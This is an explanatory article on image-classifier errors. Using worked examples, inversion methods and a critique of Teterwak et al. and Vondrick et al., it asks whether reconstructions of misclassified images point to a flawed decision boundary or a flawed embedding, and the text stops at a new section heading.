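# Flawed decision boundary or flawed embedding: what reconstructions of misclassified images show

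## Embeddings, decision boundaries and rebuilding an image from them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on photographs that people have already labelled. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, including ship, truck, dog and frog. It labels 96.73 per cent of its 5,000 test photographs correctly and gets 163 wrong, including one of a ship that it labels "dog".

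The network could have reached that answer in two ways. Before it produces a label, it converts the photograph into a list of numbers. Perhaps the numbers for this ship resembled those for a dog, so no sensible rule applied afterwards could have identified it as a ship. Or perhaps the numbers described a ship well enough, but the last step, which turns numbers into a label, put the dividing line between ships and dogs in the wrong place.

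The difference matters to anyone who wants to repair the classifier. An engineer can refit the 5,130 weights in this network's last step without changing the roughly eleven million before it. Hu and colleagues compared the network with a second model and attributed this ship's misclassification to the last step and another ship's to the embedding. Other researchers have examined embeddings more directly, by rebuilding an image from the embedding and looking at what it shows.

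### Encoder, head and boundary

The first part of the classifier, the encoder f, turns the photograph x into a list of numbers h = f(x), called the embedding. The network that mislabelled the ship is a ResNet-18, a standard design of modest size. Its encoder consists of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by an averaging step. The resulting embedding has 512 numbers.

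The second part, the head, is a single linear layer. It computes one score for each class:

z = Wh + b

W has one row of weights per class and b has one offset per class, so the score of class i, called its logit, is zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". Another function usually turns the logits into probabilities, but it keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

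Two classes i and j tie when wᵢ·h + bᵢ = wⱼ·h + bⱼ. Moving everything to one side gives

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0

which is the equation of a flat surface in the space of embeddings: a line if an embedding has two entries, a plane if it has three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent if it has 512. The difference wᵢ − wⱼ fixes how the surface tilts, and the difference between the offsets slides it back and forth. The decision boundary between i and j is the part of this surface on which both also outscore every other class.

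Only the differences between rows of W affect the label. With ten classes, at most nine of those differences are independent, so a 512-entry embedding can change in at least 503 independent directions without changing the difference between any two class scores. The embedding can therefore hold a lot of information about the photograph that does not affect the label.

The split between encoder and head is partly a convention. The usual cut is just before the final layer, which makes the head as small as possible. Hu and colleagues also tried a cut that moves a whole block of convolutional layers from the encoder into the head, so that a fault in that block is attributed to the head.

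### Two cats and a movable line

The entries of a real embedding have no names, but suppose a classifier told cats from dogs using just two named entries, ear pointedness h₁ and snout length h₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the cat score be h₁ and the dog score be h₂ + 0.6. The boundary is then the line h₁ − h₂ − 0.6 = 0, and an animal counts as a cat only if its ear score exceeds its snout score by more than 0.6, which is a strict requirement on this scale.

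One cat image has the embedding (0.8, 0.3). The embedding reflects the pointed ears and short snout expected of a cat, but the image is classified as a dog because its cat score is 0.8 and its dog score is 0.9. Lowering the dog offset from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the dog score to 0.6, which corrects the classification. Whether this is a good repair depends on how it affects images of dogs. The table adds three dogs and a second cat, whose embedding is (0.2, 0.9), perhaps because it lay with its ears flat and its face in profile.

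| Animal | Embedding | Cat score | Dog score, offset 0.6 | Dog score, offset 0.3 | Dog score, offset −0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First cat | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| Second cat | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Dog A | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Dog B | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Dog C | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

With an offset of 0.3, the classifier labels the first cat correctly and still labels all three dogs as dogs. The first cat's misclassification is a **boundary error**, meaning one that another decision rule on the same embedding would correct without causing comparable errors elsewhere.

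Changing the offset cannot correct the second cat without misclassifying dogs. Its cat score exceeds its dog score only when the offset is below −0.7, and at −0.75 dogs A and C are also classified as cats. Tilting the line would not help either, because the cat's embedding lies inside the triangle formed by the three dogs' embeddings. Under any linear head, the difference between its cat and dog scores is therefore a weighted average of the dogs' differences, so if all three dogs score higher as dogs, the cat does too. This is an **embedding error**: the embedding places the image among images of another class, so no reasonable rule based on the embedding would give the right answer.

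Whether the decision boundary or the embedding is flawed depends on which rules count as reasonable and on where all the other images lie, so it cannot be determined from a single embedding. For example, a curved rule could label everything in a tiny ring around (0.2, 0.9) a cat. It would classify this photograph correctly but mislabel any dog whose embedding fell inside the ring.

One error can also have both faults. The second cat is misclassified by a margin of 1.3 under the original rule. The correction that fixed the first cat's classification would reduce that margin by only 0.3, leaving 1.0. Hu and colleagues find the same overlap when they classify errors. They count such cases only as encoder errors, reasoning that changing the encoder will require updating the head anyway.

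### Turning the numbers back into a picture

A reader can tell that (0.8, 0.3) describes a cat when the two entries are named, but can't interpret 512 unnamed entries this way. Researchers use feature inversion to try to overcome this problem by rebuilding an image from a classifier's internal numbers. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divide the available methods into those that search for an image and those that train a second network to produce one.

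In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) reconstruct a photograph by searching for an image that produces similar numbers at a chosen layer of the classifier. They start with random noise, pass it through the classifier up to that layer, and compare the resulting numbers with those of the original photograph. Backpropagation, the calculation also used to train neural networks, then gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel to reduce the mismatch. They nudge all the pixels and repeat the cycle hundreds of times, keeping the classifier's weights fixed.

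Written out, with Φ for the classifier up to the chosen layer and Φ₀ for the numbers of the original photograph, the search looks for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how much the features of x differ from the target. The second, R, penalises images that do not look natural, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi build R from two parts. One grows when pixel values fall far outside their normal range. The other, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle.

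When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the penalty much weaker, the search still found images whose features matched the target very accurately, but the images hardly resembled photographs. For the last layer of their network, a close copy of AlexNet (an influential classifier from 2012), raising the penalty's weight on total variation a hundredfold increased the average mismatch from 5.3 to 8.5 per cent. They preferred the worse match because people could make out what the pictures showed. Such a reconstruction is therefore a compromise between matching the classifier's features and fitting someone's assumptions about what images look like.

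The other family of methods trains a decoder. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox run a large set of photographs through a fixed classifier and pair each photograph with its feature vector. They then train a second network to reconstruct the photograph from its vector, minimizing squared pixel error. The training is slow, but afterwards the decoder rebuilds an image in a single pass of about 5 milliseconds, compared with the 6 seconds per image they quote for the search.

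The search minimises error in the features, while the decoder minimises error in the pixels, so their results differ. From the higher layers of AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder produced blurry pictures with the right colours in roughly the right places. The search produced sharper pictures but lost colour and position.

Decoders also don't need a hand-made penalty, because they learn from their training set what photographs tend to look like. That knowledge affects their output. For example, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder on features computed from greyscale images, and it often gave grass and sky the right colours.

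Later work has mostly used decoders. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) apply them to transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision. They train a small inverse for each stage of the model and chain the inverses together, which takes far less computation than training a full decoder for every stage. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) freeze an encoder, train a decoder on 115,000 photographs, and use the quality of the rebuilt images to rank encoders by how much image information they retain.

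### Why one embedding fits many images

Neither family recovers the original image, because an embedding generally doesn't correspond to only one image. Part of the reason is that the embedding contains fewer numbers than the image. The AlexNet copy takes in a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and reduces it to 4,096 numbers just before its final layer. No continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one can give every possible image a different output.

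The rest of the reason is training. A classifier works better if its answer doesn't change with lighting or viewpoint, so training tends to remove such differences from the numbers. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) call all the images that share one representation an equivalence class, and treat inversion as a way to explore it. In earlier experiments, they rebuilt five visibly different images from a single code of 1,000 numbers, all practically the same to the network. When they rebuilt a photograph of a flamingo from the deepest layers, the result showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at various positions and sizes.

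Inversion methods differ in what they return from this class. A search ends at one member, and which one depends heavily on the noise it started from. A decoder trained on squared pixel error returns the average of all natural images that could have produced the vector, weighted by how likely each is, because the mean minimizes squared error. Dosovitskiy and Brox use this fact to interpret the blur. The average is sharp only where the candidate images match. If an embedding records a dog in profile but not which way it faces, the average has a faint head at both ends.

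Teterwak and colleagues avoid blurry averages by giving their decoder a random vector as a second input and training it against another network that learns to tell real images from rebuilt ones. Each random vector yields one plausible image. When they held the classifier's numbers fixed and changed only the random vector, they often got the same scene flipped left to right but never upside down, so the classifier had discarded left-right orientation and kept vertical orientation.

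### Measures of reconstruction fidelity

Researchers use at least five ways of scoring how close a rebuilt image comes to the original, and these do not always agree.

**Pixel error** is the squared difference between the two images, averaged over pixels, or some rescaled version of it. Dosovitskiy and Brox divide the distance between original and reconstruction by the average distance between two test images, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means one no closer to the original than a typical unrelated photograph. Blur can ruin a picture for a viewer but add little pixel error, because it changes each pixel only slightly. The error can also be high when a reconstruction is still recognizable. When Rathjens and colleagues inverted the late stages of an object detector, the objects were still visible in the reconstructions, but the pixel error was worse than if they had used the same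 greyish average image every time.

**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images. It comes closer to measuring what people notice, but Zhang, Isola and colleagues point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) that it works poorly when content has moved or changed shape. Inversion from deep layers produces these distortions.

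Zhang and colleagues propose **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) as an alternative. It passes both images through a trained network, normalises the activations at each position in several layers, takes the weighted squared differences, averages them over positions and adds up the layers. A lower score means the images are more alike. In tests on small image patches, distances of this type from three off-the-shelf networks agreed with human judgements 67 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for pixel error and SSIM. People agreed with one another 73.9 per cent of the time, so the gain over the older measures is real but modest. LPIPS also gives unduly good scores to decoders that were themselves trained on a similar distance. Teterwak and colleagues use this to explain why their pictures scored slightly worse on LPIPS than an older method's, even though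 human judges strongly preferred theirs.

In a **human choice** test, a person usually sees the original and two reconstructions and must choose the reconstruction closer to the original. Teterwak and colleagues ran this test with four people and 64 images per comparison. The result ranks one method or classifier against another but does not establish whether the preferred reconstruction shows the right object.

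**Feeding the reconstruction back** means running the rebuilt image through the classifier and checking its label. Teterwak and colleagues use this to test stability. Allakhverdov and colleagues use a graded version, in which they embed the original and rebuilt images and measure the angle between the embeddings.

Most of these scores don't help much with the question about the mislabelled ship. A rebuilt image could score well on the first three by matching the sea, the sky and the general layout, and still have something doglike where the hull should be. The answer depends on which category the picture shows, so a person has to look at it or a classifier has to label it.

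### What the rebuilt picture should show

If the ship's embedding is at fault and lies among the embeddings of dogs, the image reconstructed from it should look like a dog, or at least more like one than the original photograph does. Teterwak and colleagues call this a categorical shift. If such shifts explain the errors across a set of photographs, reconstructions of misclassified images should also be less faithful to their originals than reconstructions of correctly classified ones.

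If the boundary is at fault, the embedding still describes a ship, so the decoder should draw a ship. Misclassified photographs as a group should then be reconstructed about as well as correctly classified ones. In the two-number example, a decoder given (0.8, 0.3) would draw pointed ears and a short snout, recognisable as a cat even though the classifier had called it a dog. Given (0.2, 0.9), it would draw a dog, because nearly all the training images with embeddings near that point were of dogs.

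Teterwak and colleagues used embeddings from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, to rebuild images it had misclassified. The rebuilt images were faithful to the originals, so the researchers concluded that the classifier's decision boundaries were flawed. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a rebuilt image shows the information available to the classification head.

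## The case for a flawed boundary from faithful reconstructions

A classifier doesn't need a dog's colour, pose or surroundings to label an image "dog", but its logits retain some of this information. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and rough contours even from predicted class probabilities, and in a follow-up paper they rebuilt images from logits with an improved decoder. The objects in those images were often hard to make out, though. Teterwak and colleagues thought a person could identify the object in only about half of the eleven published examples they looked at.

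An unrecognizable reconstruction can't show whether the classifier's logits encode a ship or a dog. Teterwak and colleagues suspected that poor reconstructions were due to a weak decoder rather than the logits, so they built a better decoder and tested it on photographs the classifier had misclassified.

### How the decoder works

The classifier Φ is pretrained, and its weights stay fixed. It maps a photograph x to a vector of logits z = Φ(x), with one logit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Teterwak and colleagues call this vector an embedding, although it is the head's output, not its input, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about the head.

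A second network, the generator G, turns z back into an image. It follows the design of BigGAN, which Brock and colleagues published in 2018 to generate realistic images of a requested class. BigGAN normally receives the class as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen class. Teterwak and colleagues instead give G the logits, along with a noise vector ε of 120 random numbers so that it can generate different images from the same logits.

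The drawing starts from the noise. A first layer turns it into a grid of 4 by 4 positions, and four blocks then double the width and height in turn, ending at 64 by 64 pixels. The logits enter through conditional batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation takes all the values y in one channel (the responses of one filter) over a whole batch of images, and rescales them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The conditional version then stretches and shifts them by amounts that depend on the logits:

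y′ = γ(z) · (y − mean(y)) / sd(y) + β(z)

Small two-layer networks compute γ and β from the logits for each channel of each such layer, so the logits control channel strength at every scale, from coarse to fine.

A third network, the discriminator D, takes an image x̄ and a logit vector and returns one number. The number should be high for a real photograph paired with its own logits and low for a generated image:

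D(x̄, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀ Ψ(x̄)

Here Ψ is a deep network that condenses the image into a feature vector, and w₁ and W₂ are learned weights. Multiplying out gives two terms, w₁ᵀΨ(x̄) and (W₂z)ᵀΨ(x̄). The first does not contain the logits z, so it can reflect only whether the image looks like a photograph. The second is large when the image's features line up with those that W₂ derives from the logits. A convincing picture of a dog would score high on the first term but low on the second if the logits described a ship.

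The generator and discriminator train against each other, with these losses averaged over photographs and noise vectors:

L_D = E[max(−1, D(G(z, ε), z)) − min(1, D(x, z))]

L_G = −E[D(G(z, ε), z)]

Lowering L_D pushes the scores of real photographs up towards 1 and those of generated images down towards −1. Moving scores past those limits doesn't reduce L_D any further. Lowering L_G pushes the scores of generated images back up. Training updates the discriminator twice for each generator update and runs for 250,000 steps.

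Neither loss compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel, and the generator never receives the original. Any likeness between the two must come from the logits or from what the generator has learned about photographs in general. Dosovitskiy and Brox's improved decoder, by contrast, combined an adversarial loss, a pixel loss and a perceptual loss (a distance between the two images' features in a trained network), which required tuning the balance between them.

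### How close the pictures come

Teterwak and colleagues trained a decoder for each of three ImageNet classifiers. Two use the ResNet-152 architecture, a much deeper relative of the network that mislabelled the ship. One of these had standard training. The other is a robust classifier, trained so that small changes to an image rarely change its label. Its training included adversarial images, which are deliberately altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. The third classifier, Inception-V3, has a different architecture and standard training. All the decoders learned from ImageNet's training photographs and were tested on other photographs.

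To compare their decoder fairly with the older method, Teterwak and colleagues retrained Dosovitskiy and Brox's improved decoder on the logits of the robust ResNet-152. The four judges in the human choice test preferred the new decoder's reconstructions to the old one's 87.5 per cent of the time. When the new decoder made all the reconstructions, the judges preferred those from the robust ResNet-152 to those from the standard one 76.5 per cent of the time, and those from the standard ResNet-152 to those from Inception-V3 52.7 per cent of the time.

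Four people each judged 64 images, giving 256 judgements per comparison, so these percentages correspond to 224, 196 and 135 choices. Choosing at random would give about 128, with a standard deviation of 8. The preference for ResNet over Inception is therefore well within the range expected by chance, and the other two preferences are far outside it.

Teterwak and colleagues also computed LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance, on which lower scores are better:

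| Classifier | Decoder | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet-152 | Older | 0.3092 |
| Robust ResNet-152 | New | 0.3138 |
| Standard ResNet-152 | New | 0.3755 |
| Inception-V3 | New | 0.3881 |

The LPIPS order matches the human choices except in the top two rows, where the older decoder leads by about 1.5 per cent. The human vote was so lopsided that this lead probably comes from the older decoder's training on a similar distance, as Teterwak and colleagues argue. The LPIPS figures are therefore more useful for comparing classifiers under one decoder than for comparing decoders.

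Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2019 that searching for a matching image by backpropagation gave better reconstructions with robust classifiers. This could be because robust logits or embeddings hold more information, or because a robust network's gradients guide the search better. The new decoder does not use the classifier's gradients, yet reconstructions from the robust classifier were still better, which favours the explanation that robust logits hold more information.

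Across the three classifiers, the reconstructions fairly consistently keep colour, texture and the general background but lose the exact positions and number of objects. A hockey scene, for example, can come back with a different number of players. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the reconstructions lose position and left-right orientation because the classifiers are trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph under the same label. Reconstructions from Inception-V3 often looked more like real photographs than those from the standard ResNet-152 but matched the original less well. In one, a red T-shirt became a purple one with a different design.

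### The argument from misclassified images

Most of these observations come from a random sample of photographs that all three classifiers had labelled correctly. Teterwak and colleagues then examined misclassified photographs to see whether their reconstructions showed a categorical shift to the wrong class.

They reconstructed misclassified ImageNet test photographs from the logits of the robust ResNet-152 and were surprised that the reconstructions were faithful. Further examples from both the robust and the standard ResNet-152 gave the same result. They inferred that these errors come from flawed decision boundaries "rather than a semantically flawed embedding".

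Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. An error comes from the embedding or from the boundary.
2. If it came from the embedding, the rebuilt image would shift towards the wrong class.
3. The rebuilt images do not shift.
4. So the error comes from the boundary.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps hold. In step 2, however, Teterwak and colleagues write only that the reconstructions "may" reveal a shift, and the inference needs something closer to "would". If an embedding can be flawed without visibly changing the reconstruction, a faithful reconstruction doesn't rule out a flawed embedding. Step 1 leaves out errors in which both the embedding and the boundary are flawed, like the second cat in the two-number example, though a visible shift should appear in those as well.

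Step 3 rests on visual inspection. Teterwak and colleagues report that they "do not see a qualitative difference" in fidelity for misclassified images, but they give no separate LPIPS score for those images. They had four judges compare decoders and classifiers, but did not ask them to compare reconstructions of correctly classified and misclassified images. The only figures they split by correctness concern the labels the classifier gives to the reconstructions, and the misclassified group does worse on these.

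The missing score matters because a page of examples could look faithful overall even if one misclassified photograph in five were reconstructed as the wrong object. Teterwak and colleagues don't give a rate or explain how they chose the misclassified examples, although they describe the correctly classified ones in their main comparison as randomly selected. Their conclusion still covers incorrect classifications in general. Hu and colleagues traced the errors on two misclassified ships in one small network to different parts of that network, so a set of examples isn't enough to support a single explanation for all of a classifier's errors.

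The small size of the pictures is another limit. At 64 by 64 pixels, a change from ship to dog would be obvious, but ImageNet also has classes for many dog breeds, and a change from one terrier to a similar one might alter a few pixels around the ears. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily call a reconstruction faithful even if it showed the wrong breed.

### Whether the decoder would have shown a shift

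The absence of a shift is informative only if changing the logits changes the decoder's pictures. Several other experiments by Teterwak and colleagues are relevant to whether it does.

Moving in a straight line from one photograph's logits to another's changed the reconstructions smoothly from one scene to the other, with natural-looking images in between, so the decoder's output does depend on the logits. The reconstructions were also less faithful in at least one setting, when the standard ResNet-152 was given adversarial images.

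However, the decoder for the robust ResNet-152, which produced the main set of misclassified examples, is rather insensitive to some changes to the logits. Multiplying them all by a constant, from about half to about double, altered almost nothing except contrast and sharpness. This is no problem for the argument, because scaling can't change which class comes first, but random noise can change it. When Teterwak and colleagues added independent noise with variance 0.55 to each logit, the robust model's reconstructions changed somewhat but stayed recognisable as versions of the same image. With the standard ResNet-152, the content changed much more.

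That noise is not small. Over 1,000 logits it moves the vector by about √(1,000 × 0.55) ≈ 23 units. For comparison, the robust classifier's logits lay on average 43.78 units from the mean of their class, in a sample of ten classes. The noise therefore shifted the logits by roughly half that distance, and the robust pictures still held together. (Teterwak and colleagues explain the greater sensitivity of the standard network by a tighter grouping of its logits, but its average distance was 42.33, only 3 per cent less, which looks too small to account for much.)

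This suggests that an encoder could push a photograph a moderate distance across a boundary without much visible change in the robust model's reconstruction. The displacement was random, though, so the decoder might still reveal a shift toward a particular wrong class. For photographs near a boundary, we would expect a faithful reconstruction whether the boundary was slightly out of place or the encoder was slightly off. The argument for a flawed boundary is stronger for confident errors, in which the wrong class wins by a wide margin, but Teterwak and colleagues don't sort their examples by margin.

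The robust decoder also reconstructed images from outside ImageNet without retraining, including handwritten digits from MNIST, clothing from FashionMNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-100. Its reconstructions were much better than the standard decoder's. A recognisable reconstruction of a handwritten 7 shows that the logits contain information about its shape. It doesn't show that a boundary is at fault, because ImageNet has no class for a handwritten 7 and moving the boundaries between existing classes couldn't correct the label.

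### Later reconstructions

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with a fidelity score for each group. Teterwak and colleagues released the models they evaluated, so anyone could compute LPIPS separately for correctly classified and misclassified photographs. The scores would need careful interpretation, because misclassified photographs probably include more cluttered and unusual scenes, which might be harder to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to the error.

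Newer inversion work has addressed other questions. Teterwak and colleagues suggested trying vision transformers, and Rathjens and colleagues have since done so, but their aim was to find out what information each stage of the network retains.

Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, come closer to the evidence needed here. Their decoder is a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise in many small steps, guided by the classifier's last grid of features before the averaging step. They rebuilt 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs for each of three classifiers. The classifier's top label stayed the same for 63 per cent of photographs with ResNet-50, a mid-sized network of an older type, and for 76 per cent with ConvNeXt and 81 per cent with SwinV2, both modern networks. When they averaged the grid first, which leaves only the vector that normally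 goes to the head, agreement fell to between 18 and 23 per cent. They regard the pictures from averaged features as unreliable for studying a model's structure.

These percentages count how often a classifier gives the rebuilt image the same label it gave the original, even if that label is wrong. If a classifier calls a ship a dog and then calls the rebuilt image a dog too, that counts as a success. But Neukirch and colleagues also had each classifier label images rebuilt from another classifier's features, and the top labels still matched 60 to 80 per cent of the time. This set-up could test step 3 of the argument directly if one rebuilt only misclassified photographs, had a different classifier label the rebuilt images, and counted how often it gave the true class and how often it repeated the original mistake. Classifiers trained on the same photographs share some of their mistakes, so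 these counts would need to be compared with the second classifier's labels for the original photographs.

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reports SSIM and LPIPS scores for four convolutional networks, averaged over each of five datasets. The method sends a signal backwards through the classifier using derivatives computed at the original photograph, so information from every earlier layer can reach the reconstruction. A reconstructed ship could have a sharp hull because of an early layer, even if the final features had lost it. Separate scores for correctly classified and misclassified images would therefore do little to show whether the embedding or the decision boundary is flawed.

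Shu also shows that fidelity scores can depend on the size at which images are compared. On CIFAR-100 photographs enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels, a decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox's original type scored 0.603 on SSIM, while the new method scored 0.329. When Shu shrank the same outputs to 32 pixels and scored them again, the new method scored higher, by 0.444 to 0.275. A gap in fidelity between correctly classified and misclassified photographs might also depend on image size.

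Several other researchers visually inspected reconstructions of misclassified inputs and saw the opposite of what Teterwak and colleagues saw. Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, trained a classifier together with a decoder that reconstructs the input from each layer. Their network wrongly predicted that a man in a hat was not wearing one, and the hat disappears in the images decoded from successive layers. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) describes a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that also learns to reconstruct its inputs. The researchers interpret its reconstructions of misclassified photographs as showing what the model "actually perceived".

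Unlike an ordinary classifier, both systems trained the encoder to help reconstruct its input. Wu and colleagues matched the accuracy of standard networks, and they point out that their training does not force a reconstructed image to have the same label as the original, so it did not require the hat to vanish. Still, their reconstructions are weak evidence about encoders trained without this extra task.

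An earlier paper, *Style Memory* (2018), shows how a wrong label alone can produce a picture of the wrong object. Its decoder receives the classifier's class probabilities and a separate set of numbers for the style of the handwriting. The classifier took a handwritten 3 for a 5 with 71 per cent confidence, and the rebuilt digit looked mostly like a 5. Replacing the probabilities with the correct label, without changing the style numbers, made the digit look more like a 3, so the error in the picture came largely from the wrong class probabilities.

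Teterwak and colleagues' decoder also receives the wrong class, in effect, because the largest logit in its input belongs to that class. Their pictures are more striking because they did not follow the wrong class. The likely reason is that the other logits carry far more detail about the photograph than a digit classifier's probabilities carry about a digit.

*Perception Visualization* (2022) conflicts most directly with their results. Its decoder rebuilt wrong objects from a pretrained ResNet-50 with frozen weights.

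## The case for a flawed embedding from reconstructions of the wrong object

Wrong objects had appeared in reconstructions well before *Perception Visualization*. In *HOGgles* (preprint 2012, conference paper 2013), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues rebuilt images from the features of an object detector. The detector had marked a patch of water as a car, and the image rebuilt from that patch's features looked like a car. Vondrick and colleagues blamed the features, whereas Teterwak and colleagues later blamed the decision boundaries of their ImageNet classifiers.

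### Inverting a hand-designed embedding

The deformable parts model, the object detector that Vondrick and colleagues studied, slides a window across a photograph and decides at each position whether the window contains, say, a car. To decide, it compares the window with learned templates for the whole object and for its parts. It compares edges rather than pixels, using a hand-designed summary called HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). HOG divides the window into small cells and records how strong the edges in each cell are in each direction.

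HOG corresponds to the encoder here, and the learned templates correspond to the head. Training changes only the templates, so if a patch of water and a car have nearly the same HOG features, more training photographs won't help separate them.

To see what the features contain, Vondrick and colleagues learned two matching dictionaries. One, U, holds about a thousand small image patches. The other, V, holds the HOG features that go with them. A photograph x and its features y are then approximated by the same mixture α of entries:

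x = Uα and y = Vα

They fitted both dictionaries together on about a million patches, choosing U, V and the mixtures α to make ‖x − Uα‖² + ‖y − Vα‖² small over the whole set. A cap on the sum of the absolute values in α keeps each mixture to a few entries. To invert a new feature vector y, a solver finds the mixture α that best reproduces y from V under the same cap, then applies α to U to produce a picture. The dictionaries cover only 5 by 5 cells, so for a larger window the method inverts every 5 by 5 block and averages the overlaps.

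This procedure uses neither the detector's templates nor its answer, so a car in the rebuilt picture can't come from the label "car". The dictionaries do add general knowledge about photographs. The colour version that Vondrick and colleagues trained often gave grass and sky the right colours, although HOG records no colour. But a single dictionary entry is too small to supply a whole car in a larger window, so the overall shape must come from the arrangement of edges in the features.

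One of their examples suggests how water could acquire such edges. They photographed a man in a room so dark that the background was invisible, computed HOG and inverted it. The reconstruction showed the wall behind him, a lamp post and a chair. HOG largely ignores the level of illumination and amplifies faint edges, so a pattern that a person would never notice can affect the features as much as the outline of a real object.

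### False detections that look true

Vondrick and colleagues then inverted the features of some of the detector's highest-scoring false alarms on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object marked. The errors are hard to explain from the original photographs, in which the detector had marked cherries as a person and a bus as a chair. In the rebuilt pictures, the false alarms looked much like correct detections. The researchers concluded that a better learning algorithm or a larger dataset would probably not fix these errors.

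The likeness alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vondrick and colleagues chose windows that scored highly. A window scores highly when it has strong edges where the template has large positive weights. When they inverted the positive weights of several templates, the resulting images were usually recognisable as the detector's category. Any window that matches the car template very well should therefore look something like a car when rebuilt, even if its other features would allow a better rule to reject it.

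The windows are at least confident errors, so an encoder or a boundary that was only slightly off is unlikely to explain them.

### People as a better decision rule

Nobody can test every reasonable classification rule on the same features. Vondrick and colleagues instead asked people to do the detector's task using the reconstructed images, reasoning that people recognise objects about as well as any learner could. If people who see only the information retained in HOG features still mistake water for a car, a program limited to those features is unlikely to do much better.

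For each of four categories, Vondrick and colleagues collected about 5,000 windows from the detector's top detections on PASCAL VOC. About 1,000 of these contained the object, and the other 4,000 were false alarms. For every window, 25 online workers said whether the reconstruction showed the category. The researchers averaged the 25 answers to score each window, then compared the ranking by these scores with the detector's.

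In a separate test, workers saw reconstructions of windows that did contain an object and chose which of the 20 categories it belonged to. Random guessing would be correct 5 per cent of the time. The table shows both results.

| Category | Rebuilt objects that people named correctly | People's ranking compared with the detector's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 58.5% | Tied |
| Chair | 38.6% | Slightly better |
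| Cat | 19.9% | Better, with the most room for improvement |
| Person | 67.6% | Slightly worse |

As a control, workers also judged the chair windows as ordinary colour photographs, with nearly perfect accuracy. The task itself was therefore easy, and the rebuilt pictures were harder to judge because they lacked information.

The best support for a flawed embedding is that people, despite a lifetime's experience of cars, only matched the detector's templates on them. On cats, however, people ranked the windows better than the detector did, using only information that came through HOG. A better rule on those features therefore exists, and some of the false cat detections were boundary errors.

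The result for people is a problem for the whole method, because the workers did worse than a simple template on the same information, which an ideal learner should never do. Vondrick and colleagues suggest that humans tend to see people in abstract drawings. That seems plausible, and it would also help to explain why "person" scored so high in the naming test. But it means that human performance isn't an upper limit, so even for cars there could be a better rule that neither the workers nor the detector found.

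Workers also saw a picture instead of the feature vector, and the inversion loses some detail beyond what HOG discards. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) compared their dictionary method with a program that draws triangles one at a time and keeps each one only if it improves the reconstruction. That program recovered finer detail, but it took a few days per picture, while the dictionaries took seconds. The gap between rebuilt and ordinary photographs of chairs therefore overstates what HOG discards, though perhaps not by much, since they found that computing HOG on a rebuilt picture and inverting it again lost only a little more detail.

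A reconstruction can match the original pixels more closely and still be less informative about the object. Averaging the photographs most similar to a window gave a higher mean correlation with the original pixels than the dictionaries did (0.671 against 0.637), but people could name the object only 28.2 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for the dictionaries.

Vondrick and colleagues thought the detector was probably close to the limit of what HOG allows, though they accepted that it could still improve somewhat. By 2015 they had slightly narrowed their claim about false alarms, adding that detectors make many types of error and that "these particular failures" are due to HOG.

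In their 2015 paper, Vondrick and colleagues also applied the dictionaries to learned features, from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and obtained blurry pictures with roughly the right shapes and colours. They used these to study how many different images fit one feature vector. They returned to HOG to analyse detector errors, citing their budget for experiments, and did not repeat the human detector test on AlexNet. Their evidence for a flawed embedding therefore concerns untrained features. A learned encoder could have the same fault, but training can at least push its features for water and cars apart.

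### Wrong objects from a deep network

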